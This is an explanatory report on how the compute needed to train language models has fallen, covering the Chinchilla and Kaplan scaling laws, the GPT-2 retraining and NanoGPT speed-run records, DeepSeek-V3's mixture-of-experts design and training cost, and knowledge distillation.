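The savings in the table are calculated from the three sets of constants and do not appear in either paper. The refitted constants are the best guide, so a factor of two is more likely than 3.4. Gundlach and colleagues also used the rounded constants. With the refitted ones, their estimate of 3.7 falls to about 2.4, which would attribute more of the gain to the transformer but leave their total unchanged.

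The advice has mostly held up under later checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in a range of ways and concluded that its guidance is robust. The method of fitting parabolas has since been questioned too, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a study from the same year on systematic biases in it.

*Skaling* (2026) changes the Chinchilla formula itself. It keeps the separate exponents for model size and data but combines the two terms as Kaplan and colleagues did. On one large set of training runs, it predicted the loss of models larger than those in the fit with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. For the most distant predictions, the two formulas had almost the same error.

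### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, lowering the learning rate gradually over about 130 billion tokens, and had used losses from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. A model performs better if its learning rate falls in time for the end of its training, so these estimates understated how well shorter runs could do. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Their own results curved slightly, so a line fitted to small models gave a different forecast from one fitted to large models.

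Two papers from 2024 point to other causes. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, note that Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their parameter counts. The embeddings are a table that stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The table is a tiny part of a large model, but under one of Pearce and Song's formulas, a model with 10 million other parameters has another 10 million in the table. Leaving it out makes small models seem much smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster with compute. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, and counted parameters the same way. The best size then grew with an exponent close to 0.73, even though the underlying formula gave about 0.5.

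Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained real models instead. They first reproduced the 2020 result, in the version without an adjustment for batch size, which has an exponent of 0.88. Then they corrected one thing at a time:

| Set-up | Exponent for the best size |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.88 |
| Counting the operations of the last layer | 0.70 |
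| Correcting the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Tuning the optimiser | 0.52 |

The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens, so its training would end before the warm-up did. At small compute budgets, this favoured even smaller models, which could process more tokens and get past the warm-up. As a result, the optimal model size appeared to grow faster with compute.

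Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of 0.52 without lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. This is evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of the gap, even though their rule was right. The two papers from 2024 agree that the way of counting matters. Pearce and Song explain the whole gap by the counting and the small size of the models, while Porian and colleagues find that about half of it remains after the count is corrected. The two papers start from different versions of the 2020 exponent, so these shares are hard to compare. On either account, Kaplan and colleagues' result was true of small models in their particular set-up, and developers then applied it to models more than a hundred times as large.

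### Projections based on parameter counts

In 2021, a forecaster could have measured progress by parameter count and extended the trend. The Chinchilla result showed that parameter count alone does not determine performance. It lowers the projected training cost if the forecaster held performance fixed and raises it if the forecaster held parameter count fixed.

The Chinchilla result raises the projected cost if the forecaster assumed that models would keep growing. If the training text is fixed at 300 billion tokens, compute is proportional to model size, and a trillion-parameter model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the data has to grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would then need 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 70 times as much compute. A model with ten trillion parameters would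 take 100 times as much compute as the trillion-parameter model. They concluded that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for a compute budget below 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Chinchilla result lowers forecasts of the cost of reaching a given level of performance. If developers had kept to 300 billion training tokens and tried to match Chinchilla's loss only by making models larger, they could never have done so under the published constants, because the data term for 300 billion tokens is already larger than Chinchilla's size and data terms combined. Under the refitted constants, they would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times the compute used to train Chinchilla. A projection based on this approach would have shown a steep rise in cost that came mostly from a poor choice of model size.

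Thompson and colleagues fitted their projection to compute, so it does not contain this error directly. The Chinchilla result supports one premise behind their theoretical bound, that parameters must grow in proportion to data. But they expected successful networks to have more parameters than training examples, and Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Correcting the balance between model size and training data produces a one-time gain, unlike the steady yearly saving that projections usually assume. A developer already close to the best balance has little left to gain, because the loss is nearly flat around it. According to the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla can reach the same loss with about 30% more compute. For a developer who would otherwise have kept to Kaplan's rule, the gain from switching grew with the compute budget. After the switch, lower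 losses again required more compute, better methods or better data.

The amount of extra compute needed to reduce the loss is uncertain. If size and data grow together, halving the loss above E takes about 50 times as much compute with the refitted constants and about 90 times with the published ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured transformer curves that imply a factor in the thousands. They note that DeepMind used different text and a different tokeniser, but do not establish how much of the difference this explains.

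DeepMind used the saving to make Chinchilla a better model than Gopher at about the same training cost. Text then became a more pressing constraint, because the amounts in DeepMind's projections were "far beyond what is currently used to train large models", as Hoffmann and colleagues wrote.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

A rule that minimises the cost of training ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for the lowest training loss at a fixed training budget. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so if a model with N parameters learns from D tokens and later processes T tokens for its users, the total is about

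6ND + 2NT

N appears in both terms and D only in the first, so the more a developer expects people to use the model, the stronger the reason to make it smaller and compensate with more training text.

The table shows three models that would all reach Chinchilla's loss according to the refitted formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token in use |
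|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | about 100 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving the size adds 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to training and saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token processed afterwards. The smaller model therefore uses less compute overall once it has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each. Halving the size again reduces total compute only after about another 66 trillion tokens, because the training text has to grow eightfold. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough.

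Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated this trade-off in both operations and money. They concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule implies. To check that the extra text still helps, they trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of extra text at such high ratios. The model with 17.5 billion parameters in the table would therefore probably need more training than shown.

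The best ratio also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fewer tokens per parameter worked best with higher-quality text. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to get a model that is cheap to run.

Training past the optimum also affects how to interpret the record of training costs. The model with 35 billion parameters takes 30% more training compute than Chinchilla to reach the same loss, so it would count as less efficient under the definition of algorithmic efficiency used for AlexNet and its successors. Its developer deliberately used more compute in training so that each answer would need less. Where many developers make this choice, estimates based only on training compute will understate how much their methods have improved.

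## GPT-2 retrained and DeepSeek-V3: later changes in architecture and training

A developer who retrains an old model today benefits from several of these improvements at once, and from cheaper chips. GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, cost OpenAI about $43,000 in computing to train in 2019. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, beat its score for $73. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so its retraining is weak evidence about savings on large models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is better evidence. Training it took less than a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and its reported training cost of $5.6 million started an argument about whether the leading American companies were overspending.

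### The price of matching GPT-2

In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy estimates the $43,000 at list prices, with 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He compares models by their CORE score, which combines results on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and GPT-2 scores 0.2565. With nanochat, his compact open-source program for training small chatbots, he needed 3.04 hours on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model that scores 0.2585. He calculates that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

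According to Hans Gundlach in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Karpathy had already retrained GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. Willison (2025) described a 12-hour run with the first version of nanochat. The 2026 records come from the leaderboard in the *nanochat* documentation, which prices the server at $24 an hour.

| Date | Hours on eight H100s | Cost | CORE score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
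| 2019 | (168 on 32 TPU v3 devices) | $43,000 | 0.2565 | OpenAI's original |
| 2024 | about 24 | $672 | not reported | Newer chips, better text |
| October 2025 | 12 | $290 | slightly above GPT-2 | First version of nanochat |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 | New baseline |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 | $70 | 0.2578 | 8-bit arithmetic, larger model |
| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 | $66 | 0.2602 | More text per training step |
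| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 | $48 | 0.2571 | Different training text |

In March, switching to ClimbMix, an Nvidia text dataset, cut training time by 27%. The score also fell slightly, so part of the saving may have come from stopping closer to the target score.

The evidence for later records is weaker. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes AI agents that tuned the program for two days and cut the time to 1.80 hours. A blog post by Apidog, a software company, gives 1.65 hours. A run of that length would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 figure.

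### Splitting the factor of 600

The number of operations, the share of the chips' capacity used and the price of that capacity all changed after 2019. Published figures are just about good enough to separate the three changes.

Gundlach quotes Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens for GPT-2, which gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In 168 hours, 32 TPU v3 devices could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ operations at their top speed of 420 trillion per second each, so OpenAI used about 11% of their capacity. According to the *nanochat* documentation, its run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 46% of what eight H100s can do in 3.04 hours with 16-bit arithmetic, at about 990 trillion operations per second each.

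In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) made his own rough split of the 600-fold fall, but warned that he is not an expert and had not checked the split in detail. Gundlach split the earlier fall, from 2019 to the $672 run.

| Saving | Calculated from the figures above, 2019–2026 | Byrnes, 2019–2026 | Gundlach, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chip capacity | 6.3× | 6× | 10× |
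| Better use of capacity | 4.2× | 2.5× | 2.25× |
| Fewer operations | 22.5× | 40× | 3× |
| Total | about 590× | 600× | about 70× |

Gundlach's factor of 10 for chips is probably too high. He assumes 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100, but for 16-bit arithmetic Nvidia quotes that speed only when the chip can skip half the multiplications. At the ordinary speed, the chip factor falls to about 5.5, in line with the other two estimates, and the factor for better use of the chips' capacity rises to about 4.5.

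How much training GPT-2 received is much less certain. Gundlach thinks it could have been three times as much or a third as much. If OpenAI used three times as many operations, the number needed has since fallen 67-fold and chip use has improved only 1.4-fold. With a third as many, the factors are 7.5 and 12.5. The bills determine only the product of the two factors, about 94.

The saving in operations is even harder to divide between data and methods. Byrnes guesses that better data reduced the operations needed eightfold and better learning methods fivefold. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages selected for their educational value, which should help on tests of knowledge.

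The 2024 run suggests that data played a smaller role. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu and matched GPT-2 on the HellaSwag test with under 30 billion tokens, a three- to fourfold reduction. Since the January 2026 run used the same text, the remaining six- or sevenfold reduction must have come mostly from better methods, though the two runs were judged by different tests.

Gundlach doubts that even the threefold saving is due entirely to better text. OpenAI trained on its collection about ten times over, while the 2024 run mostly used each page once. OpenAI could therefore have saved compute by gathering more text of the same quality. He also points out that FineWeb-Edu might simply be closer to what HellaSwag tests.

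### The NanoGPT speed-run

A public contest called the NanoGPT speed-run removes most of these uncertainties. Entrants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a broader collection of web pages, as fast as possible on eight H100s. The target matches the loss from Karpathy's 2024 retraining of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took the equivalent of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that entrants had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025. In May 2026, a student team at Yale lowered the record to 81.2 seconds, 33 times as fast as the starting point (djdumpling, 2026).

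Cheaper chips explain none of this, and faster processing explains little of it. The contest's documentation, which Trendshift copies, compares a three-minute run on 0.73 billion tokens with the original 45-minute run on 10 billion. The later run used about a fourteenth of the tokens and took a fifteenth of the time, so it processed each token only slightly faster. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the number of operations in the record runs up to 2026, and attributes only a factor of 1.1 to anything other than fewer operations.

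One of the largest original contributions is Muon, an optimiser that can replace AdamW. Most of a transformer's parameters are in matrices, and the gradient, which indicates how to change a matrix to reduce the loss, is another matrix of the same shape, G. Mathematicians can split any matrix into

G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains a strength for each direction, called a singular value. Following G directly moves the parameters far in a few strong directions and barely at all in the others. Muon replaces G with the nearest matrix whose singular values are all 1, as Lingle, in *AdamW or Muon?*, explains, so the weak directions count as much as the strong ones.

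Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of multiplication. In the simplest version, each round replaces G with 1.5G − 0.5GGᵀG, which turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimiser makes learning from the training text over 30% more efficient and adds less than 3% to the running time. Muon improved the speed-run record by a factor of 1.35.

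One entrant made about as large a difference by using FlexAttention, an existing function in the PyTorch library. It lets a programmer skip comparisons between tokens that are far apart or come from unrelated documents in the same batch, and carries out the rest efficiently. Adopting it soon after its release made training 30% faster, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Byrnes notes that another entrant gained 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch.

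METR classified the first 77 records, which had cut the time 31-fold by March 2026. Ideas that entrants took straight from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted for 3.0, and ideas they invented for 1.6. If Muon accounts for a factor of 1.35 within that 1.6, the other inventions together account for about 1.2.

Since most of the ideas existed before the contest, the yearly rate depends on the starting date. A 31-fold gain over the contest's 22 months is 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach spreads a similar total over the seven years since GPT-2, whose design the contest started from, and gets 1.6-fold a year. Even this slower rate implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, compared with the 2.85-fold gain predicted by his experiments with colleagues. He suspects that entrants have partly optimised for the contest itself, and that the experiments missed some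 real improvements.

Training has sped up less for the larger GPT-2. On eight H100s, the time to match it fell about 12-fold between 2024 and March 2026, compared with 31-fold for the smallest GPT-2, and the 12-fold figure includes gains from new training text. Karpathy accepts only changes that work at every model size, which probably rules out many of the contest's tricks. Keller Jordan, who founded the speed-run, has said that some of them are unlikely to scale. However, when Gundlach compared training curves for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the gains looked similar, though slightly larger for the smaller model.

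The remaining savings take a lot of work. The Yale team tried dozens of ideas that failed before it found one that saved 0.6 seconds. Based on interviews with two frequent contributors, METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% takes about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, getting from 3 minutes to 81 seconds cost about $200,000 in labour and saved 66 cents per run. METR calls its estimate highly uncertain, but the work would clearly not pay for itself unless some of the ideas also helped in much larger runs.

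### How DeepSeek-V3 uses a fraction of its parameters

DeepSeek's main saving came from its mixture-of-experts architecture, which runs only part of the network for each token. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. The feedforward networks contain most of the parameters, and in an ordinary "dense" model every token uses all of them.

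In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a set of smaller networks, called experts, replaces the single feedforward network. A token then passes through the layer as follows:

1. A router compares the list of numbers that represents the token with a learned list for each of 256 experts, which gives 256 scores.
2. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. These eight process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
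4. A shared expert, which processes every token, adds its own output.

The model does not use the other 248 experts for that token. *Assembly of Experts*, a 2025 paper on combining such models, reports that 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for each token, or about one in 18. This share is larger than the share of routed experts used, 8 in 256 or one in 32, because every token also uses attention and the shared experts. If a is the number of parameters that are always used and r is the number in the routed experts, then a + r = 671 billion and a + r/32 = 37 billion. So about 16.5 billion parameters are used for every token, and the other 654.5 billion are used only when their expert is selected.

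The router also has to spread tokens across the experts. If it kept choosing the same few, the chips holding the others would be idle, and those experts would learn very little. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, which can make the model slightly worse. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that DeepSeek avoided relying on such a penalty. DeepSeek instead adjusted a small bonus on each expert's score, raising it for experts that received too few tokens.

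Mixture-of-experts saves arithmetic but not memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the idea's use in transformers to Google's GShard translation system in 2020, and concludes that DeepSeek-V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. But DeepSeek took the idea further than some well-known predecessors. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters on each token, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V2 and 28% for Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

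### Compressed attention and 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention needs. When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. DeepSeek-V3 instead stores a much shorter list of numbers for each token and uses learned matrices to recover the keys and values from it. Earlier methods saved memory by making several queries share the same keys and values, which made the model somewhat worse. According to Byrnes, compression recovers most of the lost quality. Compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it explains little of the low training cost.

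The 8-bit arithmetic, however, does make training cheaper. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for the usual 16-bit number. Recent Nvidia chips can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones and have half as much data to move. Low precision can disrupt training, so developers keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. The practical gain can be well below twofold. In Karpathy's retraining of GPT-2, 8-bit arithmetic and a slightly larger model together cut training time by only 4%.

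DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token at a time. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a way to speed up training, while *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes it as a way to improve performance.

### A tenth of Llama's compute

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count towards the operations for each token. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

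6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 11.5 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, almost entirely because it has 11 times as many active parameters. Yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek's model, before any fine-tuning, scored higher than Llama on most tests, especially in mathematics and programming. Llama 3.1 405B was the largest open model of its time and only five months old when DeepSeek-V3 came out, so DeepSeek made this saving in compute near the cutting edge, where Thompson and colleagues had suspected that gains would be smaller.

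The architecture may not account for the whole difference. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, and a larger share of mathematics and code in its training text could have raised its scores in those subjects. If mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, a factor of almost six remains to be explained. Byrnes suggests a threefold gain, to allow for DeepSeek's refinements. The 7-fold and 20-fold gains in the studies that Forethought cites could account for most or all of the difference.

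### What $5.6 million paid for

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. *LLMs4All* (2025) gives the cost as $5.6 million, which implies a rental price of about $2 per GPU-hour.

The reported figures are consistent. At DeepSeek's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, the main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours, which leaves about 120,000 for later stages. A cluster of 2,048 chips would need 54 days for the main run, and *LLMs4All* gives 55. Each chip averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second, roughly a third of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That share is plausible, and lower than the one Karpathy achieved on a single server.

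DeepSeek did not pay unusually little for each operation either. Its total works out at about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, compared with 5.5 × 10¹⁷ for the $73 retraining of GPT-2. Both are between five and six times the 10¹⁷ used in the MIT cost tables. DeepSeek's figure depends on the assumed rental price, and at the $3 an hour that Karpathy used, DeepSeek-V3 would have cost $8.4 million.

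Multiplying chip hours by a rental price covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries, the collection of training text, and earlier experiments and failed runs. For example, DeepSeek had tested much of the architecture in DeepSeek-V2, and the total does not include the cost of that model. A company also needs chips between its big runs. At $2 an hour, renting 2,048 of them for a year costs $36 million, more than six times the published figure. The $5.6 million can therefore be fairly compared with the cost of another model's final run, but not with a company's research budget or the price of a data centre.

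### The dispute of January 2025

Share prices reacted to the figure about a month after it became public. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, along with smaller models trained on R1's outputs. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Many investors apparently concluded that if a leading model cost so little to train, AI companies would buy fewer chips.

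Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, argued in an essay that month that DeepSeek-V3 was close to an existing trend of falling costs, and that companies would spend the savings on better models. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he explained that if an improvement halves the compute needed, a developer can score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements now raised efficiency about fourfold a year, faster than the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020.

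Published figures do not put DeepSeek-V3 on that trend. At fourfold a year, five months of progress would reduce the compute needed to match Llama 3.1 405B by a factor of 1.8, but DeepSeek-V3 reduced it by a factor of 11.5. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* puts the cost of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, at about $100 million. At Amodei's rate, that cost would take about two years to fall to DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million, but DeepSeek-V3 came out only seven months after GPT-4o. However, Meta had chosen not to use mixture-of-experts, so its model does not show what the best methods of mid-2024 could do, and OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o cost. Amodei knew what Anthropic's own models had cost, but outsiders could not check those figures.

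Byrnes disputes the trend itself. He argues that Amodei's rate implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over about seven years of work on transformers, but he can find less than a tenfold gain from better learning methods since 2018, excluding the transformer. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the chips have to wait for each other, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the company is only getting the normal benefit of the chips it bought.

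8-bit arithmetic raises the same problem, because a forecaster who counts the gain under both hardware and algorithms will project costs that fall too fast. Byrnes has never trained a language model and says he feels odd correcting Amodei on the subject. His objection is strongest against using fourfold a year as a long-run rate, since progress could have been slower in earlier years.

### Open models after DeepSeek-V3

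Other Chinese developers soon trained models with similar amounts of compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's. GLM-4.5, which Zhipu AI released the same month, also has 32 billion active parameters but was trained on 23 trillion tokens, which took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to METR, both companies used Muon, so within a year of first being shown to work on a model with 124 million parameters, the optimiser was being used on models thousands of times larger.

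*Assembly of Experts* reports that DeepSeek had released six models with the same architecture by June 2025, including a revised DeepSeek-V3 and a model for proving mathematical theorems. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3's trained parameters, so DeepSeek did not have to pay to train on the 14.8 trillion tokens again.

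## Distillation and the cost of following

DeepSeek saved money on R1 by starting from parameters it had already paid for. A developer can also reuse a trained model by training a new one to imitate its outputs, a method called distillation. The existing model is the teacher, and the new one, usually smaller, is the student. Distillation can greatly reduce the cost of matching what a model can already do, but somebody has to train the teacher first. If a developer trains a teacher only to produce a single student, the two together cost more than training an equally good student without distillation.

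### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves accuracy, but running every network for every user is expensive. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained one small network to reproduce the combined predictions, an approach that Rich Caruana and others had pioneered.

The student gets information that ordinary labels lack. The label on a photograph of a BMW gives only the correct class, while a trained network also assigns a probability to every wrong class. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

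Such probabilities are often too small to influence training, so Hinton and colleagues made them more even. A network first gives each class i a score, zᵢ, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it moves probability from the likeliest class to the others. Training then works as follows:

1. Run the teacher on an example at a high temperature. The resulting probabilities are the soft targets.
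2. Run the student on the same example at the same temperature, and measure how far its probabilities are from the soft targets.
3. If the example has a label, also measure how far the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1 are from the label.
4. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce a weighted average of the two errors.

The combined loss is

w × T² × H(teacher, student at T) + (1 − w) × H(label, student at 1)

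where H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of the gap between a target p and a prediction q. Hinton and colleagues got the best results with most of the weight on the soft targets. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it. Once trained, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

The table shows how this works for an invented teacher with three classes.

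| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's scores | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Suppose one student gives the same scores as the teacher, and another gives 5 to the carrot and 0 to the truck. Both give the car a probability of 0.9933, so both have a loss of 0.007 on the label. On the soft targets at T = 5, the loss is 0.83 for the student that matches the teacher and 0.99 for the one that confuses cars with carrots. Training on these targets also raises the second student's score for the truck. After multiplication by T², the gradient on that score is more than 100 times as large as at a temperature of 1.

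On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft targets, it made only 74. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because Hinton and colleagues trained the ordinary small network without any of the usual protections against overfitting. In a second experiment, they removed every 3 from the distilled network's training images. After they corrected one parameter for that class, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

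In speech recognition, averaging ten networks raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single network trained to imitate them reached 60.8%. That network took no more computation to run than an ordinary one, but producing it took about eleven training runs instead of one. Training one network on a collection of 100 million photographs had taken Google about six months, so Hinton and colleagues ruled out training a full set, which would have taken years.

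### Learning from a teacher's text

For a language model, the classes are the tokens that could come next. A student trained on soft targets gets a probability for every possible token at each position in a text. A developer can instead train the student on text the teacher generates, which gives it only the one token sampled at each position. With the invented teacher above, a student would see "garbage truck" about seven times in 1,000 samples and "carrot" about once in 22,000. Text therefore contains much less information per token, but a developer can collect it without access to the teacher's probabilities and can discard wrong answers. People now use "distillation" for both methods.

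In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from soft targets, to imitate Google's BERT. Most earlier researchers had distilled models for a single task, but Sanh and colleagues did it during general training. They combined the soft targets with ordinary prediction of missing words and a term that aligned the two models' internal values. DistilBERT was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's performance on tests of language understanding.

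DeepSeek used the second method to make small reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first taught DeepSeek-V3 to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. The score of an early version, R1-Zero, on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers.

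DeepSeek then had a partly trained R1 answer a large set of problems several times each, and kept only the correct answers. It added examples of writing, translation and other tasks, for a total of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. According to *AraReasoner* (2025), the small models distilled from R1 include four with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters based on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The largest of these four reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

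By the 6ND rule, training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over 4.3 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one four-thousandth of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3. If R1-Zero's answers were as long on average as those in the collection, generating them and learning from them took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, ten times as much as the student's training. The student also started from Qwen2.5's parameters, so it needed little compute because of earlier investments by both Alibaba and DeepSeek.

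DeepSeek reports that its student models beat the original chat versions of the same models. This suggests that R1's answers were useful training material, but it does not show how much better distillation is than reinforcement learning on the small models themselves.

### Distillation against ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, made the comparison at equal compute for general training on text in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best in their tests.

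With limited text or compute, students with an already trained teacher reached a lower loss than models of the same size trained normally. With enough of either, ordinary training always caught up, though larger students kept their advantage for longer. A student imitates a teacher that models the text imperfectly, so unless the teacher is ideal for that student, the student keeps some of the teacher's errors. A model that learns directly from the text is limited only by its own size.

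Past some point, student models got worse as their teachers got stronger, because the students could no longer imitate them well. A teacher's effect on its student depended on the teacher's loss, regardless of how the developer had divided compute between the teacher's size and its training text. A larger teacher with the same loss did not produce better students, and it took more compute to run.

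When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best student always had a higher loss than a model trained normally with the same total compute. They found this unsurprising, since otherwise an indirect way of learning to predict text would beat the direct one. They advise distilling only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. They measured loss on one collection of English web text, so their thresholds may not apply to models that learn reasoning from a few billion tokens of checked answers.

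### Dividing the teacher's cost

Busbridge and colleagues add up the cost of distillation in three parts. With the usual approximations, the total for one student is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they learn from. The first part is the compute for training the student, the second is the compute for running the teacher over the student's text to get the teacher's probabilities, and the third is the compute for training the teacher.

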